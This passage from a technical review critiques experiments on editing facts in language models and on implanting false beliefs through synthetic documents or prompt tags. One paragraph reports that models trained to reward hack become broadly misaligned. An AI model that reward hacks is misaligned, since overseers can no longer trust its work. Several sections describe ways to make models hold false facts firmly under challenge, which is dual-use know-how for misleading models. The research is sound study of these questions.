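With both unseen, every PropMEND result is 7 to 11 points below the lower figure. The edited models did worse than a model would have done by remembering the three entities and picking one at random, so they must often have failed to connect the invented subject with any of those entities. The questions were not too hard for the model when the text was in the prompt, since the in-context baseline scored 51.9 on them.

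These results don't prove that PropMEND picks at random, because a model that properly worked out a third of the questions and failed the rest would get the same average. The wrong answers would distinguish the two cases. If the question asks for the capital of the country where Jacobson spent his adult life, "Washington" or "Beijing" would show that the edit linked him to the right three countries but mixed them up, while "Paris" would show that it didn't link him to those countries. Another way to distinguish the cases is to include a second chain with the same relations and different entities, as *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) does for hypernetworks.

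### Tests with one link for each person

Giving each invented person a single link avoids the choice among three. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used this design in one experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They made 17 sets of about 20 facts, where each fact connects a fictional person to a real entity, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". After training Llama 3 8B on one set, they asked it questions about the entity that named only the person, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The model had to answer without writing out any steps.

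The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of the questions that named the real entity. Its knowledge of the real entities therefore limited it to roughly 65% of the two-hop questions. It answered about 20% of them, a little under a third of that limit.

Balesni and colleagues also ran a version in which they invented both facts and trained the model on them in separate documents. The model could state each fact, but its two-hop accuracy was no better than chance. Tests that use only invented facts may therefore make propagation look impossible when it is only unreliable. The researchers found the contrast surprising and did not explain it.

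Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the experiment with a slightly larger version of the data (18 sets and 1,380 questions) and compared ordinary fine-tuning with a new method called LEGIBLE. When LEGIBLE trains a model on a fact such as "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", it also trains the model to produce the same internal state for the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" as for the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. LEGIBLE uses no two-hop questions in training, so its score can't come from practice on the kind of question being tested.

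| Two-hop accuracy | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Ceiling (question names the real entity) | 67% | 66% |

Shi divides each score by the ceiling and concludes that, on Llama, fine-tuning recovers a quarter of the second hops and LEGIBLE about three-quarters. This calculation includes the 8% that the model got right before training. Subtracting that 8% first gives 15% for fine-tuning and 69% for LEGIBLE, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes fine-tuning look worse.

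On Controlled RippleEdit, LEGIBLE raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 8% to 34%, and from 4% to 21% on a held-out set. The reported wins and losses imply that these tests had only about 340 and 90 questions. The 34% score is much lower than PropMEND's on familiar material, but PropMEND's training had included those entities. Choosing at random among three known entities would also give almost exactly 34%. The same model reached 41% with one link for each person, against a ceiling of 66%, so distinguishing three links may be a separate difficulty. The tests also differ in other ways, including how many facts the model learns at once.

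### Held-out subjects on a larger scale

Controlled RippleEdit has 37 unseen entities and 7 unseen relations, which isn't many for a test of generalisation. In July 2026, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov introduced a much larger test, MegaWikiQA, in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*. They built it from Wikidata5M, a knowledge graph with about 4.6 million entities and 822 relations, by following random paths of one to four facts and turning each path into a question. One example is where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born.

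The training set has 1.25 million questions. For each question, a hypernetwork receives four facts, one from the path and three chosen at random, and generates a small set of weight changes for a frozen language model. The main test has 10,000 questions about facts that don't appear in training. Three other tests use questions about philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which the researchers withheld entirely from training. One keeps the original wording, one rephrases the questions, and one is multiple choice.

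Dhankhar and colleagues report the loss, which is lower when the model finds the right answer more probable, and fit it with a power law $\mathcal{L} = a x^{b}$. If $x$ is the size of the language model, doubling it multiplies the loss by $2^{b}$. Their exponents correspond to these reductions in loss for each doubling:

| Method | Main test | Withheld subjects | Withheld, rephrased | Withheld, multiple choice |
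|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 14.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 15.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 15.9% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 6.8% |

The hypernetwork improved fastest with size on the withheld subjects, but its lead over full fine-tuning was negligible when the wording was unchanged. Enlarging the hypernetwork itself helped less. Doubling its width cut the loss by 6.7% on withheld subjects and by 2.5% when the questions were rephrased.

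This can be consistent with PropMEND's results, where a larger hypernetwork and more data did not help with entirely new material, because the two studies measure different things. A power law describes how quickly the loss falls, and the loss can fall a long way before a model gets more two-hop questions right. The withheld subjects were also easier to begin with. The base model's accuracy on them was about 4.8% above its average for the other subjects, and the researchers give this as the reason the losses on the two tests are so close.

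The withheld subjects also aren't new in the sense of PropMEND's hardest test. The abstract refers to unseen entities and relations, but the dataset's statistics show only that the withheld and training subjects share no entities or facts. A relation such as place of birth could easily occur both in philosophy and in the training subjects.

MegaWikiQA also has the ambiguity that Controlled RippleEdit removes, because nobody checked whether the model knew the other facts in each path. In the Marie Curie example, the head of government is François Bayrou, who became prime minister of France in December 2024, after the release of the Qwen2.5 models used in the study. Many other questions don't need a second fact, because the supplied fact is the last one in the path and contains the answer. This happens 52% of the time if the four path lengths are equally common.

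The paper is inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork receives those facts during the test. One passage says that none of the methods has access to them then, while another says that the hypernetwork generates its weight changes from them. If the hypernetwork does receive them, it has an advantage over the fine-tuned models. If it doesn't, the test covers facts that no method has taught the model. Dhankhar and colleagues say they are not studying knowledge editing, and their results are better read as evidence about training on a large body of facts than as evidence that a single new fact propagates.

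## Experiments that test how the model reached its answer

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, even when the model has every fact it needs. Hua and colleagues read the model's reasoning to find out, which works only if the model writes out its steps. Other experiments change the question, the surrounding facts or the model itself, so that the model gives a different answer if it takes a shortcut than if it uses the edited fact.

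### Asking the opposite

The simplest change is to add the word "not". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used this to test edits such as the one that makes English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. They also made edits with negated sentences, which gives four combinations:

| Name | Edit | Test prompt | Should the model answer "English"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | Her mother language is English | Her mother language is | Yes |
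| PN | Her mother language is English | Her mother language is not | No |
| NN | Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is not | Yes |
| NP | Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is | No |

The score is always the share of cases in which the model outputs the object named in the edit. It should therefore be high for PP and NN and low for PN and NP. The researchers tested nine methods that, like ROME, tie the new object to the subject's name. They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, in per cent:

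| Method | PP (should be high) | PN (should be low) | NN (should be high) | NP (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 97.4 | 76.3 | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| EMMET | 97.0 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| NAMET | 98.4 | 70.2 | 97.8 | 81.4 |
| PMET | 97.0 | 76.0 | 97.0 | 86.4 |
| PRUNE | 97.8 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.6 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 69.2 | 97.8 | 81.0 |
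| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7 | 66.9 | 97.0 | 75.6 |

The methods barely differ, and all of them produce the wrong answer most of the time. The choice of dataset matters more, as the averages over the nine methods show:

| Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.5 | 71.9 | 97.3 | 82.4 |
| zsRE | 95.2 | 86.6 | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| MQuAKE | 92.4 | 59.0 | 91.8 | 77.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 73.2 | 6.2 | 69.4 | 44.6 |

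The paper says that every method collapses on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact the models rarely gave the new object after "is not". The edits still had some effect there, since the edited models gave the new object a higher probability than the old one after "is not" in 76–81% of cases. A model that had taken in the edit should prefer the old object, because changing Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English makes "is not French" true.

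The high NP scores follow almost directly from how these methods work. They compute the key from the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux", and therefore the key, is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Only the value can differ between the two edits, and the methods set it to make the model output "English" in both cases.

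The PN scores are harder to interpret because Liu, Xu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model or for the fact in the prompt. Language models often handle negation badly. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models wrongly flag negated statements as hallucinations, and that inserting 1,000 negated facts with AlphaEdit helped only slightly. An unedited Llama might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so about 70% of the time, the edited fact would be behaving like a fact learned in training.

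A second test in the same paper avoids negation. It asks whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true, so the model can't answer by repeating the new object. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Llama produced the new object in 98.2% of cases but answered that the statement was true in 64.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%.

Shortcuts don't explain all of this gap. The true-or-false prompt begins with instructions, which Yang and colleagues found lowered scores even on direct questions. The scoring also lowered accuracy by dropping statements that the model called true both before and after the edit while keeping those that went from true to false. A high score isn't conclusive either. After EMMET edited Qwen, the model called 74.1% of the MQuAKE statements true but produced the new object in only 38.2% of cases. A damaged model that calls most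 statements true would get this result, so the test should include matching false statements.

### Adding a second chain

*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* studies SHINE, a hypernetwork that reads a text and generates an adapter (a small set of weight changes) for the model Qwen3-8B. A fact can then be in the model's original weights, the adapter or the prompt. The paper's benchmark, MHRBench, has 2,400 two-hop and 2,400 three-hop questions, and it varies which of these places holds each fact needed for an answer. Some facts are real ones that Qwen3-8B can recall, and the others are about invented people and things.

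In one example, the adapter contains the fact that the Ruethsel Corpus is stored at Wevkreosk Archive, and the prompt contains the fact that the archive's curator is Koask Spolklaen. The question is who curates the archive where the corpus is stored. Spolklaen is the only curator in the prompt, so the model can answer correctly without using the adapter.

MHRBench-Dual removes this shortcut by adding a second chain with the same relations but different entities, such as another manuscript in another archive with its own curator. The researchers ask the same question about each manuscript. A model that combines the facts should change its answer when the manuscript changes, while one that only matches the word "curator" has no basis for choosing between the two names.

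The table gives the share of answers in per cent. The dual-chain figures are averages over the two questions.

| First fact in | Second fact in | Single chain, right answer | Dual chain, right answer | Dual chain, answer from the other chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Prompt | 80.1 | 81.3 | 4.8 |
| Prompt | Original weights | 83.0 | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Original weights | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
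| Adapter | Original weights | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 | 3.9 |

A large gap between the last two columns is the best evidence that a model combined the facts. A drop from the single-chain score is less informative because adding a second chain also gives the model more to handle. With the first fact in the prompt and the second in the original weights, accuracy fell by 20 points, but the model almost never gave the other chain's answer.

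The fourth row corresponds to an ordinary propagation question, which combines a new fact in the weights with a second fact from the model's training. SHINE answered almost none of these correctly. With a single chain, it gave the bridge entity 97% of the time, for example answering "Morocco" when asked for the capital of the country that an invented register was about. With dual chains, it named the right bridge entity in 48% of cases and the other chain's bridge entity in 46%. This suggests that the adapter had made both entities available without reliably linking either to its subject, even though the single-chain result looks like perfect recall of the injected fact followed by a failure to take the next step.

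When the first fact was in the original weights and the second in the adapter, the model found the right bridge entity 88% of the time, but it usually stopped there.

The shortcut alone can't explain the fall from 96.4% to 1.7%. A model that ignored the adapter and picked one of the two curators at random would be right about half the time, whereas 88% of this model's answers matched nothing in either chain. The single-chain score overstated the model's ability, but something else also went wrong when the researchers added the second chain.

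Strict matching may account for some of the failures. In one three-hop example, the model answered "Wamjol Myrfeol" instead of "Wamjov Myrfeol", and the test counted this as unknown. Near misses like this could hide some correct reasoning when the adapter holds the final answer, as in the last row. Even in that row, the model favoured the right chain by almost four to one, so it did sometimes combine the two facts.

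SHINE answered 22–68% of three-hop questions with a single chain correctly, depending on where each fact was. With two chains, it chose the two final answers at similar rates, regardless of which one the question asked for.

These results come from one hypernetwork, and another, such as PropMEND, might do better.

### Strong and weak propagation

The most controlled way to study how a model uses an edit is to train a small model in a world where every fact is known. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, did this with an artificial knowledge graph of 2,000 entities and about 40,000 facts. Each two-hop question follows a chain

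$$e_0 \xrightarrow{r_1} e_1 \xrightarrow{r_2} e_2,$$

where $e_1$ is the bridge entity. The edit changes the first fact so that $e_0$ leads to a different entity, $e_1'$, for which the second relation gives the answer $e_2'$. If $\hat{y}$ is the edited model's answer to the two-hop question, then

$$\text{strong propagation: } \hat{y} = e_2', \qquad \text{weak propagation: } \hat{y} \neq e_2.$$

In the example of the British prime minister's party, strong propagation requires the answer "Labour". Any answer except "Conservative", including "Keir Starmer" or nonsense, counts as weak propagation. The test uses only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that changed the answer to the direct question.

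Niu compared four designs, with five models of each. The standard transformer has 12 layers, each with its own weights. The looped one has three layers and runs them four times. The other two designs add a shared memory, a set of 128 small networks that the model uses at three points in its computation. In each model, the edit changed the weights that had the most effect on the direct answer.

| Design | Strong propagation, range | Strong, mean | Weak propagation, range | Weak, mean |
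|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00–0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.33 | 0.18 |
| Looped | 0.04–0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10–0.38 | 0.19 |
| Standard with shared memory | 0.71–0.96 | 0.81 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.90 |
| Looped with shared memory | 0.78–0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.92 |

The looped models reached the correct new answer about nine times as often as the standard ones, but the two designs had similar rates of weak propagation, which counts any change from the old answer. In one standard model, the edit changed 33% of the answers, but only 3% became correct. A test that checks only whether the old answer has gone would therefore count a lot of damage from the edit as propagation.

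In every case Niu tested, the looped models with memory used the same one of the 128 networks for a given fact, whether the question was direct or two-hop. The memory makes such a difference because changing that network changes the fact wherever the model uses it.

A standard transformer has no such common store. It runs each layer once per token, so it has to identify the bridge entity early enough for later layers to look up the second fact. An edit in a late layer can change the answer to the direct question but comes too late to affect the second lookup. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli and Padrés Masdemont, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In the small models it studied, facts became readable mainly near the end of a standard stack of layers but earlier in looped models of the same total depth.

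The near-zero result for the standard design is weaker evidence than it looks, because those models never learned to answer two-hop questions outside the combinations covered in training. They had probably memorised the answers they got right, and editing the first fact wouldn't be expected to change a memorised answer. The looped models are a better comparison because they did learn to combine facts in new ways. Edits to them still mostly failed to carry over to two-hop questions. Four of the five looped models scored 0.11 or less, and the upper end of their range comes from a single model. Niu searched less thoroughly for the best place to edit in the looped models than in the memory models, so a different edit might work better.

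The experiment can't show how often edits propagate in large language models, because most of these models have no separate memory with parts that an editor can change one at a time, and they learn each fact from many differently worded texts. It also can't show that adding such a memory to a large model would have the same effect.

Some of the looping results may carry over. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examined Ouro, a family of pretrained language models that run all their layers four times. The first pass was enough for nearly every one-hop question, but it failed on 42% of two-hop questions in the smaller model and 35% in the larger one. The study supplied the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't test edits.

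### Where the second hop looks for the fact

Experiments on pretrained models support the idea that an edit has to be in the right place. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* used ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J, which has 28. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a reworded direct question about the edited fact and on the two-hop question:

| Layers edited | First fact edited: direct | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: direct | Second fact edited: two-hop |
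|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Edits to the first fact worked best in early layers. For the second fact, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made direct answers much worse but more than doubled two-hop accuracy. This fits the view that a model looks up the second fact in deeper layers than the first. Zhang and colleagues saw the same order in their eight-layer models, where the bridge entity was readable by layer 5 and the final answer became more probable only in later layers.

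The paper tries to fix this by copying the edit into several layers. Copying it into six raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the whole gain came from edits to the second fact, where the answer is the edit's new object. Accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3% on edits to the first fact, where the model still needs another fact to reach the answer. The copies also cut the neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 76.3 to 17.0. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the model repeating the new object more often.

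Besides layer depth, another obstacle is that these edits depend on the subject's name, which a two-hop question leaves out when the edit changes the second fact. Shi tested this with AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B and found that two-hop accuracy was 58% when only the first fact was edited and 9% when only the second was.

To find out where the second hop gets its information, Shi replaced part of the model's internal state. When a question asked about "the country of citizenship of" some person, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of that phrase with the state the unedited model has after reading the country's name in a neutral sentence. On one set of questions, doing this at a single layer from 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. The swap did not help in late layers.

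Shi then looked at the same position in edited models, using 213 MQuAKE questions in which an edited first fact leads to an unedited second fact. The middle column shows how often the hidden state at layer 24 was closer to the new bridge entity than to the old one. By that layer, the second hop has finished using the hidden state. CaKE is a method that adds practice questions written for each edit.

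| Method | Closer to the new entity | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37–38% | 30% |
| CaKE | 37–38% | 27% |
| AlphaEdit | 71% | 53% |
| LEGIBLE | 100% | 71% |

Before any edit, the state was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions, so fine-tuning moved it surprisingly little. For example, after an edit that changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, the fine-tuned model still wrongly gave Rome as the capital of that country. In other cases it named the new country instead of answering the question about it, such as answering "England" when the question was about England's head of state.

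LEGIBLE trains the model to produce the state that this measure detects, so its 100% score isn't surprising. The swap gives stronger evidence because it changes the state directly. When Shi put the new entity's state into Qwen2.5-7B models edited with fine-tuning and other methods, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Using the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. Putting the old entity's state back into models edited with LEGIBLE lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

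Most of the failure after fine-tuning came from the bridge, but the edits may also have damaged the model's ability to use the second fact. The same swap gave 68% in the unedited model, 13 points higher than in the fine-tuned model, which suggests some damage. Shi's conclusion that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong is therefore slightly too strong.

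## Open-ended tests of whether a model believes an implanted fact

Most of the tests so far ask for a short answer and compare it with a list of accepted answers. People seldom use facts only to give short answers. Someone who thinks cakes bake best at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, will write different recipes and argue with anyone who recommends the lower temperature. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested models for this wider kind of behaviour. They define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They measure it by whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activations resemble those for true statements.

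They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, which settles some of the questions that a bare counterfactual leaves open. For synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with the best of 20 system prompts that Claude wrote to make the fact convincing, and with AlphaEdit, for which they split the description into single-sentence edits.

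### The tests and their results

The examples below use the cake fact. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from guessed quantities. The one below is related to the cake fact because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

| Test | Example | Fact in the prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | Uses the fact, except the most implausible ones | Mostly doesn't | Uses the fact, except the most implausible ones |
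| Causal implication | Which heat-safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Uses the fact | Mostly doesn't | Uses the fact |
| Fermi estimate | What do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? | Uses the fact | Mostly doesn't | Uses the fact |
| Instruction to doubt | "Answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught" | Large drop | Low | Small drop |
| Debate | Another model argues against the fact for four turns | Often gives the fact up | Low | Mostly keeps it |

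The prompt and the 40,000 documents score about the same in the first three rows and differ only on the challenges. A test that measured only whether the model uses the fact would therefore have rated the two methods about equally.

AlphaEdit's poor results are only limited evidence about weight editing in general. Like ROME and MEMIT, it suits simple triples, and Slocum and colleagues had trouble fitting their facts into that form. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is compact enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment, and adding that detail makes the edit noisy. AlphaEdit also worked from a list of sentences, whereas the documents came to about 20 million tokens. Giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

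### What the judge counts as using a fact

The open-ended questions have no answer key because nobody knows, for example, what bakeries would spend on maintenance if cakes baked at 450°F. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response better fitted a description of the false world or one of the real world.

Scores on downstream tasks and causal questions aren't comparable because unclear responses are scored differently. On downstream tasks, the judge is told to call a response ambiguous when in doubt, and the score leaves out ambiguous responses. If 70 of 100 responses are ambiguous, 24 fit the implanted fact and 6 fit the real one, the score is 80%, although only 24% of all responses fit the implanted fact. On causal questions, a response that never mentions the false fact counts as belief in the true one.

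For Fermi estimates, the judge counts specific false claims in the response as evidence of belief, but not a number that merely moves in the expected direction. This avoids reading too much into the number, but it gives more credit for mentioning the fact than for using it. For example, one implanted fact is that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, and one question asks how much tuition revenue graduate programmes combining psychology and finance bring in. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million. The model with the fact in its prompt cited the Fibonacci effect and estimated $23.0 million, while the AlphaEdit model did not mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model's mention of the fact seems not to have affected its estimate. Comparing many estimates from the edited and unedited models would test more directly whether the fact changes the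 numbers.

The training documents may also contain the consequences being tested. According to the description behind the Fibonacci fact, high-frequency trading firms now build the effect into their algorithms, and one downstream task is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. The trained model's answer includes the same invented researcher and institute as the description. As with some direct questions, a model may be able to answer this open-ended task by copying from its training documents.

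With the total held at 40,000 training documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the implanted fact in indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact more broadly. The improvement could also occur because more varied documents cover more of the situations that the test might ask about. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could search the documents for each consequence of the fact and separately score the consequences that never appear.

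### Challenging the model

The challenges are meant to detect role-play, because a model that treats a fact as an instruction to pretend can pass most of the other tests. When Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, it scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but its scores dropped sharply when the prompt also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model also stuck to the false fact much less often than the document-trained model did, at least for facts that weren't absurd.

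In another example, Kansas voters rejected an August 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. When told that its training had included something false, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment passed, while the prompted model gave the real result. In a debate, the document-trained model defended the false result with further details from the invented world.

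More time to reason didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that training for reasoning may not teach models to question what they already believe. If so, we can infer little from this test about models that have learned to do that.

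Simulated web search results that contradicted the implanted fact were far more effective than argument at getting the edited model to abandon it. But the same kind of search result, when it supported the false fact, also swayed the unedited model away from the true one. Giving way to a search result is therefore poor evidence that a model's belief was shallow.

### Reading the model's activations

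A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Slocum and colleagues trained one to separate true from false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. With both prompting and document training, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the true one as false, except for the most implausible facts. Since prompted models abandon the same facts under pressure, passing this probe isn't sufficient evidence of a deep belief.

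In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time to classify the remaining one. The probe detected most of the false facts. It missed three of the five about events shortly before the model's training data ended, and all those about later events. The misses on later events are unsurprising, because the model had learned nothing that contradicts those facts.

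A probe that flags an implanted fact as false may be detecting something other than the model's disbelief. Synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" much more often than web pages do, and the probe partly detected how normal or unusual a statement seemed. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such traces of the training, but they can't do so fully if documents about false facts use more of this language than documents about true ones.

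*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is about as hard as checking whether it holds any other belief. In both cases, role-play or sensitivity to context could explain the model's answers.

### Facts that fail and consequences that don't follow

Document training worked worst on facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, how likely the unedited model was to choose the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation on most measures of success.

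That is a small set of facts for such a conclusion, with nine in the most implausible category and five in each of the other three. A single fact can therefore move a category's average by up to 20 points. The published list of "false" events also includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which happened. The researchers explain that in their false versions, surprising events didn't occur, so the list may give the true version by mistake.

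Other studies found less propagation from the same kind of training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in downstream tasks. The study tested attitudes more than facts, which may account for some of the difference.

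In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), early models stated the implanted belief when asked but often failed to use it in tasks. In response, the researchers removed two parts of the recipe that Slocum and colleagues had added, the ordinary web pages and a masked marker at the start of each document. Those parts are meant to stop the model from bringing up the fact where it doesn't belong, so efficacy and specificity can conflict here too.

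Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a more distant consequence. Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flaws in their training tasks, can become broadly misaligned. Hoping to break that link, Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. An instruction during training that allowed the hacking did prevent the broader misalignment. They conclude that such documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override existing ones.

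A contributor to an online research forum measured neighbouring beliefs directly. The experiment implanted three implausible facts in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used a probe to estimate how likely each model considered 20 related statements per fact. For a new dwarf planet, one such statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the average change in the estimated probability:

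| Implanted fact | 3B, the fact | 3B, related statements | 8B, the fact | 8B, related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic varies from place to place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the larger model, related statements became more likely for only one of the three facts. In the smaller model, the change spread more widely, but estimates for unrelated control statements (20 per fact) also changed. The related statements are only probable consequences of the facts, so it is unclear how much their estimates should change. The probe is also questionable because it gave the dwarf planet claim a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model before any training, which suggests that it responds to how plausible a statement sounds.

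### Training one model to adopt any fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts, which is one reason these studies cover so few facts. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tried to train a single model to adopt any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested the model with new facts in the tag. Their belief rate is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in either its reasoning or its answer.

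On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first hundred facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. In the appendix, the rate for 100 facts is 0.54 when answers that cite the prompt are excluded, so the higher figures may include some of those answers.

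The trend also looks weaker in a larger model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but mostly by openly following the tag. In at most 20% of responses, it acted on the fact without citing the prompt.

The harder tests use 25 facts, one of which makes New York the capital of Canada and places it in the Himalayas. A downstream task asks for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's climate and altitude. A Fermi question asks how many metres above sea level the capital sits, which is much more closely related to the fact than a question about a bakery's budget. Another asks how many years separate the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account", wording that is practically an instruction to follow the prompt. On causal and Fermi questions, the tagged model came close to models trained on documents about the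 single fact, except for events after its training data ended. Slocum and colleagues had found that such events were among the easiest to implant. The tagged model has no knowledge of its own about these events and tends to treat the prompt as true.

Push-back was a harder test, in which the user asks whether the fact is accurate and then says twice that reliable sources contradict it. Over 80 facts with four conversations each, the original model kept to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the tagged model in 47%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the tagged model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag raised its rate to 55%, still below the rate for models trained on a single fact.

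Sutradhar and Roger warn that this last step makes their measurements harder to trust. The reward is nearly the same as the belief rate, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact more strongly. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, for example, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached a perfect 1.0.

They therefore added a measure that they hadn't trained against. The Jacobian lens converts activations in the middle of the model into the words they point towards. The researchers counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "mistaken" just after the model had read the fact:

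| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about this fact | 0.006 | |
| Trained on documents about another fact | 0.324 | |
| Tagged model | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The tagged model seems not to register the fact as false. But its training also lowered the count for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the effect may be a general loss of the signal. Before reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts the model would defend when challenged (correlation 0.03). The lens is better at distinguishing between models than at distinguishing firm beliefs from weak ones within a single model.

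Sutradhar and Roger also checked for a side effect that ordinary specificity questions would miss. They asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Training on documents about one false fact raised this to 34.3%, compared with 11.6% for the tagged model. Evidently, a model that learns a false fact can also become more likely to accept other invented things as real.

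### Accepting both the old answer and the new one

Many of these tests make the model or the judge choose between two versions of the world, so they can't show whether a model would accept both. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked about each version separately. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight models from four families on ten short sentences about each fact. They then replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training.

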